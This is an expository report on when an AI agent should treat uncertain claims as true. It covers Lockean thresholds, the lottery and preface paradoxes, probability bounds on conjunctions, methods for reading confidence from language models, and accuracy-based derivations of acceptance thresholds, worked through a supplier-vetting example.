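# From Credence to Commitment: How AI Systems Should Decide What to Treat as True

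## Why an agent with degrees of confidence needs yes-or-no commitments

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps. It looks things up, calls other software, writes text and takes actions that have effects outside the conversation. At many of these steps, the agent must treat some claim as true without being certain of it. Philosophers and decision theorists have long asked when that is reasonable, and engineers now face the same question when they decide what an agent may do with a claim that is very likely but not certain to be correct.

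In what this report calls the twenty-claim example, an agent vets a supplier for a company. It collects twenty claims, including the supplier's registration number, its bank account and the expiry date of a safety certificate. It is 95% sure of each claim, and the claims are independent of one another. The agent must write a report that states them, then place an order based on that report. It treats as true whatever it is at least 90% sure of, so all twenty claims pass. But the probability that all twenty are true is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 0.36, so the report more likely than not contains an error, even though the agent had good grounds for each claim.

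### Credence, acceptance and commitment

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief explains credences through betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to $0.75 for a bet that returns $1 if it is open, so their credence that it is open is 0.75. An agent is well calibrated if, over many cases, the claims it holds with credence 0.95 turn out true about 95% of the time, and likewise at other levels.

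Acceptance means treating a claim as settled for the purposes of some reasoning or action. In the encyclopedia's example, a person about to climb a ladder tests it in various ways until they accept that it is stable, then stops testing and climbs. A loud creak would reopen the question. A commitment is an accepted claim, or an adopted plan, that the agent keeps relying on until something makes it reconsider. Michael Bratman's *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) argued that acceptance depends on context, so a person can reasonably accept a claim for one purpose and not for another. In the essay's 1999 reprint, Bratman starts from agents who have limited resources and need to coordinate. Their earlier plans determine which problems they reason about later and rule out conflicting options. Once the supplier agent has adopted the plan of ordering from this firm, it stops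 comparing firms and works out quantities and dates.

The simplest way to get from credence to acceptance is the threshold rule, which philosophers call the Lockean rule. Under this rule, an agent accepts a claim exactly when its credence in the claim reaches a set level. In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) define the accepted set as all claims φ with P(φ) ≥ λ, where P is the agent's probability function and λ is the threshold. They require λ to be above one half so that the agent never accepts both a claim and its negation.

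A second requirement, conjunction closure, is that an agent that accepts A and accepts B also accepts "A and B". The threshold rule does not guarantee this. The twenty-claim agent accepts each line of its report but cannot accept the report as a whole. The lottery and preface paradoxes arise from the same failure. Flaminio and colleagues also point out that the rule conflicts with logic only when the agent combines two or more accepted claims. Anything that follows from a single accepted claim is at least as probable as that claim, so it passes the threshold too.

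### Believing a claim, relying on it, acting

How confident an agent is in a claim, whether it relies on the claim in a given task, and what it then does are three different things. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, use two cases to separate the first two. Hannah has made three sandwiches and told Sarah that the one on the right is almond butter. When a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah hands over the sandwich on the right. In the second case, the visitor is a nephew with a severe peanut allergy. Sarah cannot tell almond butter from peanut butter by eye, so she gives him the tuna sandwich. Her evidence about the sandwich on the right is the same in both cases, but she relies on Hannah's word only in the first, because in the second a mistake would be fatal.

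An agent can also treat a claim as true while having little confidence in it. A scientist may work within a theory without thinking it literally true, and a user may tell an agent to assume that the certificate is valid and draft the contract. Staffel, in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, describes the usual view that acceptance is voluntary in a way that belief is not, since a person can decide to treat a claim as true but can't decide to find it convincing. Usage varies, and Staffel, like Ross and Schroeder, ties belief itself to treating a claim as true in reasoning. The difference matters to designers because they can't set a language model's confidence by making a rule, but they can make rules about which claims the agent may rely on.

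Acting is separate from relying on a claim. The supplier agent can rely on the bank account number to fill in a draft order and never send any money. If it doubts the number, it can also send one cent to that account to see whether the transfer arrives.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

The example assumes the agent has a credence of 0.95. In practice, someone has to extract that figure from a language model, and there are several ways to do it.

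A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each candidate token. Combining the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into one score gives a measure of the model's confidence. A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase, or ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and check how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures how much these answers differ in meaning. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict, for example, whether the answer will be right or whether repeated samples will agree.

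A developer's access to a model limits which methods they can use to estimate its confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, 16 of which require internal states that are unavailable in closed models. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) notes that most deployed models do not even expose token probabilities. Developers can often use only stated confidence and repeated sampling.

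These readings can differ widely for the same answer, partly because they measure different things. A token probability depends on the answer's exact wording and the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only the preceding text, across five open models and four question sets. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence figure. The order of the answers changed as well as the scale of the scores, and the chance that a correct answer outscored a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 would therefore accept quite different claims about suppliers depending on how the prompt was formatted.

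A model's stated confidence has some basis in its internal processing. Kumaran and colleagues, working mainly with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, found that a representation of confidence forms just after the answer, before the model has to report a figure. When they transplanted that representation from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the reported confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The representation also accounted for variation in stated confidence that token probabilities could not explain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats stated confidence and a calibrated confidence score as two lossy readouts of a richer internal signal, which would explain why they agree only in part. In the same study, that internal signal separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly, with a score of 0.59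 where chance is 0.5.

The number a model reports can nonetheless be nearly useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt only asks for a percentage. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models to express their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The strongest correlation between any two formats was 0.25. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet when a model had put its confidence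 at 90 or higher, it still passed 26.8% of the time. Stated confidence also hardly correlated with the readings from probes of the models' internal states (0.086). These are small models from an older generation, and larger ones may well do better, but the results are a reason not to treat a model's "95%" as a property of the claim.

Ghosh and colleagues also show why good calibration is not enough for a threshold rule. On 842 questions that the models answered correctly about 28% of the time, stated confidence, after adjustment on separate data, had a lower calibration error than agreement among samples (0.037 against 0.070) because it stayed close to the average. A forecaster who gives 28% for every answer is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell anyone which answers to keep. Agreement among samples was about twice as good at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but took roughly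 ten times as much computation. The twenty-claim agent might have the same problem as that forecaster. If 95% of what it looks up is correct and it reports 0.95 every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its threshold filters out nothing.

### Why the agent cannot carry probabilities everywhere

A perfect Bayesian, an ideal reasoner that updates exact probabilities on all its evidence and weighs every outcome by its probability, would not need acceptance, since it could choose each sentence and payment directly from its credences. As Staffel recounts, Richard Jeffrey raised this challenge in 1970 and doubted that ordinary belief adds anything of value to degrees of confidence.

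An actual agent has to produce outputs that leave little room for degrees of confidence. It either makes a tool call or doesn't, and a database field for an account number holds one number. A sentence can include a hedge, and a database can have an extra column for confidence, but the payment program that reads the row must still send the money or hold it. Such outputs only force the agent to choose, which an ideal Bayesian also has to do. The choice becomes acceptance when later steps take the account number as given and no longer use the 0.95 confidence in it.

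Suppose an agent writes a report of twenty claims and has a credence of 0.95 in each. Those credences don't determine how likely the whole report is to be correct. If exactly one claim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, the report is certain to contain an error. If all twenty claims come from a single document that is either genuine or forged, so that they are all true or all false, the chance that the whole report is correct is 0.95. To tell such cases apart, the agent needs the joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of true and false claims. Twenty claims have 1,048,576 combinations, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. If the claims are independent, the agent doesn't need the full table, and compact statistical models keep only selected dependencies. But an agent that leaves out a dependency has already treated something uncertain as settled.

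Computation is a burden even in small problems. Staffel imagines someone who wants to know whether it will rain at a tennis match but has forgotten whether the match is in New York (credence 0.48), Boston (0.48) or Los Angeles (0.04). The chances of rain are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, and the full calculation gives 0.772. Ignoring Los Angeles and averaging the other two gives 0.8, which is close enough for most purposes. Ross and Schroeder make the same point about a man choosing between two trains to return a DVD on time. He weighs the chance that one train will skip his stop, but takes the fares for granted and ignores the possibility of a mugging. If he weighed everything, he wouldn't decide before the shop closed. He also couldn't start by deliberating about which possibilities to ignore, because that would raise the same problem. Some claims must therefore count as true by default,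 though Ross and Schroeder add that the default must be dropped when an error would have very serious consequences.

Ignoring Los Angeles simplifies the reasoning, but the reasoner then has to adjust the remaining credences. Those for New York and Boston should each rise from 0.48 to 0.5, as if the reasoner had learned that the match was in one of the two. Staffel argues that making such adjustments properly in every new context is too demanding for people, who probably use simpler methods and end up with somewhat incoherent attitudes. Kinney, in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, describes Staffel's model of the adjustment as no more tractable than exact Bayesian updating. Faster hardware can handle more claims before the computation becomes impractical, but the number of combinations still doubles with each added claim.

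Instead of using the table, a developer could ask the model for the probability of a combination whenever one is needed, but the answer may not be consistent with the model's other estimates. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models by comparing each direct estimate with the one implied by the model's own estimates of the parts. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two estimates were within two percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 did well on some problems but badly where the target was a conjunction of linked sub-claims and the evidence was purely verbal. Their gaps there correspond to roughly 15 to 20 percentage points near the middle of the scale. Models can also violate simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) puts this violation for the open model Qwen3.8-27B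 at 0.293 when the probability is read from the first token of the answer and 0.122 when the model states its confidence. The best models are now consistent enough to be worth asking directly about combinations, but a weaker model could mislead the agent badly.

The people and programs that use an agent's output also often need a definite answer. The manager who approves the order wants to know whether the certificate is valid, and can do little with twenty separate hedges and no account of how they interact. Accounting software needs a single account number. Many agents already convert confidence into a definite step at a fixed cut-off. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that decline to answer or call a search tool when uncertainty crosses a threshold, and describes such triggers as simple but brittle. It also describes how errors can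 build on one another when one agent passes on an uncertain claim and the next treats it as fact. In the supplier case, the ordering software may never receive the 0.95.

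## What happens to probability when accepted claims are combined

The lottery and preface paradoxes, both from the 1960s, show how a person can have good grounds for each of many claims and still be unable to accept them all together. They look alike, but the probabilities combine differently in each, and the two philosophers who devised them drew different lessons.

### The lottery and the preface

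Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox in a talk in 1959 and published it in 1961. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, quotes a version with a fair lottery that has a million tickets and one prize. Ticket 1 loses with probability 0.999999. If high probability is ever enough reason to accept a claim, it is enough here, so a reasonable person accepts that ticket 1 will lose. The same argument works for every other ticket. By conjunction closure, the person must then accept that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose, then that the first three will, and eventually that no ticket will win. But they also accept that one ticket will win, because the rules guarantee it.

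Kyburg blamed conjunction closure, and Richard Foley later also defended giving it up. On this view, a person may accept each of the million claims but should not combine them all into one. Kyburg jokingly called the insistence on combining claims in every context "conjunctivitis". Another option is to accept only claims that are certain, but Kyburg replied in 1963 that this would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world.

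David Makinson found the other puzzle independently of Kyburg, in a mathematics textbook whose author took the blame for its remaining errors. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) imagines a writer who believes each of the claims s₁ to sₙ in a new book. Because readers found mistakes in the writer's earlier books, the writer also believes that at least one of these claims is false. The writer knows that these n + 1 beliefs cannot all be true, yet there is good evidence for each of them.

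Makinson's example seems to show that a person can rationally hold beliefs that they know to be incompatible. The 1965 paper qualifies this, because "rational" can describe each belief or the whole set, and the example only establishes that each belief is rational. Makinson tentatively concluded that the set as a whole is not rational. The writer in the example would then have to change it, a result Makinson called "perhaps unwelcome". The 2012 paper leans more towards accepting such a set.

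In that later paper, Makinson treats the two lessons as complementary. Combining accepted claims leads to inconsistency in the preface story, which contains no numbers, so the mathematics of probability is not the source of the problem. The same inconsistency also arises in the lottery, where the probabilities are exact, so the vagueness of everyday belief is not the source either.

### Why a book is not a lottery

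In a lottery, each losing ticket makes the others likelier to win. Ticket 1 starts with one chance in a million. Once half a million other tickets have lost, it has one chance in 500,000, and once all the others have lost, it is certain to win. In a book, however, one correct sentence often makes the others likelier to be correct, since an author who copied one date correctly probably copied the next one correctly too. If the claims are independent, one being correct doesn't change the probability of the others.

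Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, used this difference in designing OSCAR, an automated reasoning program. Pollock holds that nobody should accept that any particular ticket will lose. Suppose a ticket costing one dollar has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion dollars. The ticket is clearly worth buying, but someone who accepts that it will lose has no reason to buy it, whatever the prize. The argument assumes that a person who accepts a claim must rely on it in every decision. Bratman rejects this assumption in his account of acceptance.

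Pollock cannot reject the claims in a book in the same way. Suppose colour vision is 99.9% reliable. Then 10,000 independent colour judgments have a more than 99.99% chance of including at least one mistake. If that were a reason to reject each judgment, nobody could trust their eyes, or any other source that sometimes errs. Pollock therefore concludes that a reader may accept each claim in a book, and even accept that all of them are true, although books of that kind usually contain errors.

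This last step is hard to accept. Pollock calculates how likely one claim is to be false given that all the others are true. For the supplier agent, that probability is 0.05. But the agent does not know that the other nineteen claims are true, and the probability that all twenty are true is still only 0.36.

*Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (Doerpmund, 1997) gives a counterexample to Pollock's test. In a lottery with a million tickets, there is a 99% chance that one ticket wins and a 1% chance that none does. Suppose that all but one of the tickets have lost. It is then about 10,000 times as likely that the draw has no winner as that the last ticket wins. Under Pollock's test, this defeats the belief that somebody will win, so the reasoner may conclude that every ticket loses, even though the probability of that is only 1%. Yet each losing ticket still makes the others more likely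 to win, as in an ordinary lottery.

Databases can also contain unintended lotteries. Doerpmund repeats an example from the computer scientist David Poole, in which a program knows only that Tweety is a bird. Birds normally fly, so Tweety is not an emu or a penguin. Birds are normally within a certain size range, so Tweety is not a hummingbird. Every kind of bird is unusual in some way, so the program can rule out every kind, although Tweety must belong to one of them.

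The twenty-claim report would become a lottery if an auditor announced that exactly one line was wrong, without saying which. Each line would still have a 0.95 probability of being true, but once the agent had confirmed ten lines, the probability for each remaining line would fall to 0.90.

### The sum bound

There is a limit to how much probability a conjunction can lose, and it holds whatever the dependence between the claims. "A and B" is false if A is false, if B is false, or if both are. Adding the chance that A is false to the chance that B is false counts the cases where both are false twice, so those cases have to come off once:

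1 − P(A and B) = (1 − P(A)) + (1 − P(B)) − P(A and B both false)

The last term cannot be negative, so leaving it out gives an upper limit:

1 − P(A and B) ≤ (1 − P(A)) + (1 − P(B))

We can add a third claim by treating "A and B" as a single claim and repeating the step. For any number of claims, the chance that their conjunction is false is at most the sum of the chances that each claim is false. In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine state this limit, the sum bound, for every valid deduction, since the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false.

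The sum bound gives the worst case for a conjunction. The best case is the probability of its least likely part, because a conjunction can never be more probable than any of its parts. With every claim at 0.95, the figures are:

| Number of claims | Worst case | If independent | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.9025 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.857 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.599 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.95 |

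Each line of the supplier report has a probability of 0.95. The probability that any two lines are both true is at least 0.9, which meets the threshold, but for three independent lines it drops to about 0.86. An agent that knows nothing about how the lines depend on one another can conclude only that the probability of all twenty being true is between 0 and 0.95.

The range is wide because the individual credences determine the average number of errors but not how the errors cluster. At the bottom of the range, exactly one of the twenty claims is always false. At the top, all twenty are true or false together, as when they come from a single document. An intermediate case is a report whose claims come from four independent documents, five from each, where every document is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The probability that the whole report is correct is then 0.95 to the fourth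 power, or about 0.81. An agent that records the source of each claim can make a much better estimate than one that keeps only the twenty credences.

Adams and Levine also show that the worst case can occur whenever the conclusion needs every premise. If each premise has uncertainty ε (its chance of being false), the conclusion is guaranteed a probability above zero only when there are fewer than 1/ε premises. When ε is 0.05, nineteen premises are guaranteed a joint probability of at least 0.05, but with twenty the joint probability can be zero.

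To guarantee a probability of at least 0.9 that the whole report is true, the agent has to keep the sum of the twenty claims' uncertainties at or below 0.1. Divided equally, that allows 0.005 per claim, so each needs a credence of at least 0.995. Knowing that the claims were independent would lower this requirement only to about 0.9947. Independent errors this rare seldom occur together, so the sum of the uncertainties is only slightly higher than the probability of at least one error. A planner can use the same arithmetic to divide a risk allowance among the steps of a plan.

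### Conclusions that do not need every claim

An agent can make more use of uncertain claims if its conclusion would still be true with a few of them wrong. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 report that they are Democrats. Concluding that exactly 629 are Democrats would be rash, since one wrong answer could make that false, but concluding that at least 600 are is much safer.

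If n claims each have uncertainty ε, the conclusion that more than a of them are true has an uncertainty of at most ε / (1 − a/n), however the claims depend on each other. This follows from the average number of errors, which is nε. The conclusion is false only when there are at least n − a errors, so the probability of that, multiplied by n − a, cannot exceed nε. For example, if 1,000 survey answers each have a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion that more than 900 are right has an uncertainty of at most 0.2.

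In the supplier report, the claim that at least eighteen of the twenty lines are correct is guaranteed only a probability of at least two thirds. If the lines are independent, its probability is about 0.92, which passes the threshold. To guarantee a probability of 0.9 without assuming independence, the agent would have to weaken the claim to "at least eleven". Adams and Levine call some inferences "deceptively deductive" because they look like pure logic but have no support without an assumption of independence.

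More evidence can also help less than one would expect. Suppose the agent wants to know whether twenty records all belong to the same company. It could match the first record with the second, the second with the third and so on, which takes nineteen matches. If it is 95% confident in each match, the uncertainty of the conclusion could be as high as 0.95. Comparing every pair takes 190 matches, and the uncertainty could still be as high as 0.5, by Adams and Levine's formula for this kind of inference (nε/2, where n is the number of records and ε is the uncertainty of each match). The extra matches do not help more because a single record from another company makes nineteen of the 190 false at once.

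### How many claims it takes to make a contradiction

The sum bound also shows how large a set of accepted claims must be before it can contradict itself. If the claims' chances of error add up to less than 1, they have some chance of all being true, so they must be consistent. At a threshold of 0.9, the chances of error for nine accepted claims add up to at most 0.9, so the probability that all nine are true is at least 0.1. Ten accepted claims can be inconsistent. In a fair ten-ticket lottery with one winner, each ticket has a 0.9 probability of losing, but all ten cannot lose. In general, an inconsistent set needs at least 1/(1 − λ) claims, where λ is the threshold, which is 100 claims at a threshold of 0.99 and a million at 0.999999.

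Consistency is a low standard, since nine consistent claims may have only one chance in ten of all being true. The twenty-claim agent is also consistent if its claims are independent. Its credence that the report contains an error is 0.64, below the threshold, so it accepts neither that the report is correct nor that it contains an error. With 45 such claims, the probability of at least one error would pass the 0.9 threshold. Like Makinson's writer, the agent would then accept every line of the report and also accept that some line is wrong.

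### Attempts to keep conjunction

Most useful reasoning combines claims, so an agent that gave up conjunction altogether would lose most of it. To order from the supplier, for example, the agent needs both the right account number and the right address. Agents commonly treat a claim as certain once it passes the threshold, and combine it freely with others until something forces them to drop it. Makinson calls this "quick and dirty" and admits to following it in earlier work. It suits a reasoner with little time or memory, and has appealed to computer scientists working on inference for AI.

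Makinson objects to treating accepted claims as certain when combining them. People and programs can often keep at least a rough record of how sure they are, and it is foolhardy to discard it. The practice also has no rule for when to stop combining claims, and without a stopping point the lottery paradox returns. And if the reasoner really treats accepted claims as certain, it is unclear why it should use only conjunction and not all of classical logic. Classical logic includes monotony, the principle that a conclusion drawn from some information still follows when more information arrives. Uncertain reasoning cannot work that way, since new information often overturns a conclusion.

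Ernest Adams, in 1966 and 1975, and Judea Pearl, in the late 1980s, found a precise way to keep conjunction without monotony. They count a rule of inference as sound if raising the probabilities of its premises close enough to 1 brings the probability of its conclusion as close to 1 as desired. Conjunction passes this test. For twenty claims, premises at 0.995 each are enough to give the conjunction a probability of at least 0.9, and premises at 0.9995 each are enough for at least 0.99. Monotony fails because a new premise can reduce a claim's probability to zero from any value below 1.

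The problem is that this test fixes the number of premises first and then lets their probabilities rise. In a lottery, the number of premises and their probabilities rise together, because each ticket becomes likelier to lose only when more tickets are added. Makinson therefore objects that the approach again allows accepted claims to be combined without restriction, which brings back the lottery paradox. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that probabilities can be as close to 1 as the reasoner likes, and an agent usually has to work with the credences it has.

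Buntine (1991), in *Some Properties of Plausible Reasoning*, makes the same point with two versions of one logic. In the version with numbers, each default conclusion has an upper limit on its error. A million statements of the form "person i will not win", each with an error of one in a million, together imply that nobody will win, but with an error of up to 1, so the conclusion is uninformative. The version without numbers, which is close to Adams's logic, yields "by default, nobody will win" with no sign that anything has gone wrong. Buntine sees little reason to use this version, since adding up the errors takes almost no effort. He recommends a full probabilistic analysis instead when the errors are large or a decision depends on fine comparisons.

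### Conjunction as a lossy rule

Makinson proposes to keep using conjunction while tracking the total possible error. He compares the rule to lossy image compression. Each use may lose some probability, but the maximum loss can be calculated, so a reasoner can apply the rule a few times if the premises start well above the threshold.

Each premise starts with its own uncertainty. A step that uses one earlier result and loses no probability, such as drawing a logical consequence from it, leaves the total uncertainty unchanged. When the reasoner reaches the same conclusion in two mutually exclusive cases, it keeps the larger of the two totals. When it joins two claims, it adds their totals. In the supplier example, joining the registration number to the account number gives a total of 0.10, and adding the certificate's expiry date raises it to 0.15. A threshold of 0.9 allows at most 0.10, so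 the agent needs better evidence or has to stop treating the combination of all three as settled.

The total can greatly overstate the risk. In the four-document example, it reaches 1 after twenty claims, although the true chance of an error is 0.19. It also counts a claim twice if the reasoning uses it twice. But it never understates the risk, as long as the starting credences are right.

There is no similar limit on how much new information can lower a probability. The agent may be 99.9% sure of an account number from an invoice and then read that the supplier closed the account yesterday. Johnson and Parikh showed that most possible additions do little harm. In their illustration, a probability above 0.95 stays at 0.94 or higher for about 99% of them. Makinson replies that one unlucky addition, or one chosen by an opponent, is enough to destroy the conclusion. An agent that keeps an error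 total therefore has to recalculate it when its evidence changes, rather than add a little to the old figure.

### When to tolerate a known contradiction

Makinson's writer could remove the contradiction in three ways, but Makinson finds a drawback in each. The writer could drop the belief that the book contains errors, which would be overconfident. The writer could delete claims until the rest were almost certainly correct, but that would leave a very thin book. To reach 0.9, the supplier agent would have to cut its twenty independent lines to two. Or the writer could check every claim again, which Makinson recommends as long as the time and effort are bearable. In a lottery, one can suspend judgement about every ticket until the draw, but Makinson imagines doing so and saying nothing, in the faint hope of a win, while a friend spends far too much on tickets.

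Makinson concludes from these cases that a reasoner may tolerate a known inconsistency if the smallest set of claims that contradict one another is large and if dropping or revising claims to remove the contradiction would have serious drawbacks. No exact number makes a set large enough, but Makinson finds the lottery convincing with a million tickets and much less so with a dozen. Although anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, a reasoner can derive the contradiction only by joining nearly all the claims involved, and by then the running total of error is so high that the conclusion has no guaranteed probability.

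If the supplier report gives two different expiry dates for the same certificate, the agent should resolve the conflict before placing the order, since only two claims are involved and a phone call to the issuer may settle it. Now suppose the agent has 45 independent claims and good reason to think that one of them is wrong. The claims contradict that belief only when all 45 are taken together, and checking them all again may cost more than the order is worth. The agent can keep the claims along with the warning that one is wrong, provided that it does not rely on many of them at once.

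## Accepting each claim that passes a threshold

An agent that follows Kyburg and Foley in giving up conjunction closure compares its credence in each claim with the threshold. It treats "A and B" as a separate claim that must pass on its own.

In later work with Choh Man Teng, Kyburg put the rule in terms of error: accept a claim whenever the chance that it is false is at most some small number ε. With ε at 0.1, this is the supplier agent's rule. In *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, van Eijck and Renne (2014) study the logic of a similar rule, under which an agent believes whatever has a probability above a fixed level. One of their examples is a race between three horses whose chances of winning are in the ratio 3:2:1. If the level is one half, the agent believes that horse 1 or horse 2 will win (probability 5/6) and that horse 1 or horse 3 will win (2/3). Both can be true only if horse 1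 wins, but the agent doesn't believe that horse 1 will win, because the probability of that is exactly one half.

Foley gave the account its standard form in the early 1990s. On Foley's view, to believe a claim is just to be confident enough of it, and the belief is rational exactly when that much confidence is rational. Scott Sturgeon later adapted the idea to evidence too rough to support an exact figure. If the evidence supports only a range of credences, such as 0.9 to 1, being that confident works the same way as passing a threshold. This suits language models, since different readings of a model's confidence rarely give the same number.

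Silva points out in *The Lockean Thesis* that keeping conjunction closure can also require someone to believe a conjunction they can tell is much more likely to be false than true.

### Where the threshold comes from

According to Silva, philosophers agree on little about the height of the threshold except that it lies somewhere between one half and 1. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, and Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, derive it from the value of being right and the cost of being wrong. Suppose that accepting a true claim is worth T, accepting a false one costs L, and not accepting a claim is worth nothing either way. If the agent's credence in the claim is p, the expected payoff from accepting it is

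pT − (1 − p)L

This is positive when pT is greater than (1 − p)L, which is the same as

p > L / (T + L)

If accepting a false claim is nine times as bad as accepting a true one is good, the threshold is 0.9. If it is twice as bad, the threshold is 2/3, the same cut-off as in the test by Ghosh and colleagues. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. A designer who sets an agent's threshold at 0.9 is therefore treating one false claim as bad enough to cancel out nine true ones, even if they didn't intend to.

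With T at 1 and L at 9, each line of the supplier report has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so the twenty lines together have an expected score of 10, however the errors cluster. If exactly one line is always wrong, the agent scores 19 − 9 = 10 every time. If all twenty lines come from one document that is either genuine or forged, it scores 20 with probability 0.95 and −180 with probability 0.05, which again averages 10. If the lines are independent, accepting the further claim that all twenty are true has an expected score of about −5.4, so the agent does best to accept each line but not their conjunction.

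### Accuracy without a demand for consistency

Dorst's argument belongs to epistemic utility theory, which derives rules of rational belief from the aim of being accurate. Dorst scores every set of claims that an agent could believe, including inconsistent sets, by adding T for each true claim and subtracting L for each false one. Dorst shows that the sets with the highest expected score are those that contain every claim with a credence above L/(T + L) and no claim with a credence below it. Including a claim with a credence of exactly L/(T + L) doesn't change the expected score. Easwaran had proved the same result earlier, as Dorst acknowledges.

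The proof needs few assumptions. One is separability, which means that the score of a set is the sum of the scores of its members. Adding a claim then raises the expected total whenever the claim's expected score is positive, whatever else the set contains. Dorst also assumes extensionality, so the score for a claim depends only on whether the agent believes it and whether it is true. Every true belief then adds the same amount T and every false one subtracts the same amount L, so the threshold is the same for every claim. Dorst requires L to be greater than T to keep the threshold above one half. If L were less than T, an agent could raise its expected score by believing both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails.

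Most of the disagreement is over a further assumption, which Dorst calls Accuracy First. Under this assumption, no set of beliefs may be ruled out in advance for being inconsistent or for leaving out a conjunction of beliefs it contains. Carl Hempel, Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher also asked what to believe given how valuable truth is and how bad error is, but they ruled out such sets from the start. Dorst thinks this is the only reason they did not arrive at a threshold rule. In *Deductive closure* (2012), Levi reviews his long-standing disagreement with Kyburg over whether to rule them out.

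Accuracy alone gives the agent no reason to satisfy that requirement. Suppose again that an auditor has announced that exactly one of the twenty lines is wrong. An agent that accepts all twenty knows that they can't all be true, but it is certain to score 10. Dropping one line would restore consistency but lower its expected score to 9.5. The nineteen remaining lines, together with the auditor's announcement, would also imply that the dropped line was the wrong one, which has a probability of only 0.05.

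Easwaran defends inconsistent sets without starting from credences. One of Easwaran's examples has three possible situations, and it can be adapted to three certificates, exactly one of which is a forgery. An agent that accepts each certificate as genuine is right twice and wrong once, so it scores 2T − L whichever one is forged. This is better than accepting none if L is less than 2T, and worse if L is more than 2T. The agent can work this out without knowing how likely each certificate is to be the forgery.

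The same method supports some logical requirements but not others. When L is greater than T, an agent that accepts both a claim and its negation loses L − T whichever is true, so it should accept at most one of them. It also shouldn't accept a claim without accepting what follows from it. Swapping the claim for its consequence would never lower the agent's score, and would raise it whenever the consequence was true and the original claim false. But no such argument shows that the agent must accept what follows from two accepted claims together.

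Dorst wants to reduce beliefs to credences, whereas Easwaran takes beliefs as basic and uses probabilities only as a mathematical device for showing that a set of beliefs is coherent. Easwaran's approach is attractive in practice for language models because a developer who doesn't trust any reading of a model's confidence can still look at which claims the model accepts and check whether some other set would score better in every possible case.

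### One threshold or many

Dorst does not think a single threshold fits every claim. Someone about to flip a fair coin three times will say they think it will land heads at least once, which has a probability of 0.875. The same person may not yet think a new particle exists, even if the chance is 0.9 according to a study.

In another of Dorst's cases, Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people hold one each. If someone asks who will win, it is natural to answer "I think Steve will", although he is more likely to lose. If one person, Peterson, holds the other 520 tickets instead, the natural answer is Peterson, although Steve's chance is still 0.48. Dorst explains this by how bad it is to be wrong. Before anyone asks, a wrong belief about the winner might be twice as bad as a right one is good, which gives a threshold of 2/3. The question presupposes an answer,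 which makes a wrong guess less serious. Once the loss from a wrong belief falls to 0.923 times the gain from a right one, the threshold drops just below 0.48 and the belief that Steve will win passes. When Peterson holds the other tickets, the threshold only has to drop below 0.52 for an answer to pass. On this view, beliefs are best guesses about whatever matters in the context. T and L still measure accuracy here, although practical stakes can also move a threshold.

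Dorst argues that movable thresholds do not let an agent choose a threshold to fit any belief, because the values of truth and error fix the thresholds, and these values are constrained. In particular, making it easier to believe a claim must make it harder to believe its negation, so that the agent never believes both.

Variable thresholds can lead an agent to accept a combined claim but not one of its parts, which cannot happen with a fixed threshold. Suppose the supplier agent requires 0.99 for a bank account number but only 0.9 for an address book entry, which combines an account number with a street address. The agent would accept an entry at 0.92 but would not accept its account number alone at 0.95. To prevent this, a designer has to give every combined claim a threshold at least as high as the highest threshold among its parts.

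Dorst also tries to do without separability, so that the value of a belief may depend on what else the agent believes. Dorst argues that what it is rational to believe should not depend on the sequence in which the agent considers claims, just as renumbering the questions on an exam should not change which answers are reasonable. Dorst again derives a threshold for each claim from this condition, but still assumes that adding a true belief always raises the score and adding a false one always lowers it. That is plausible for accuracy but not for an order that succeeds only if all twenty lines are right, because once one line is wrong, another correct line adds nothing to the order's success. The agent can use the accuracy results to decide which lines to put in the report, but not whether to place the order.

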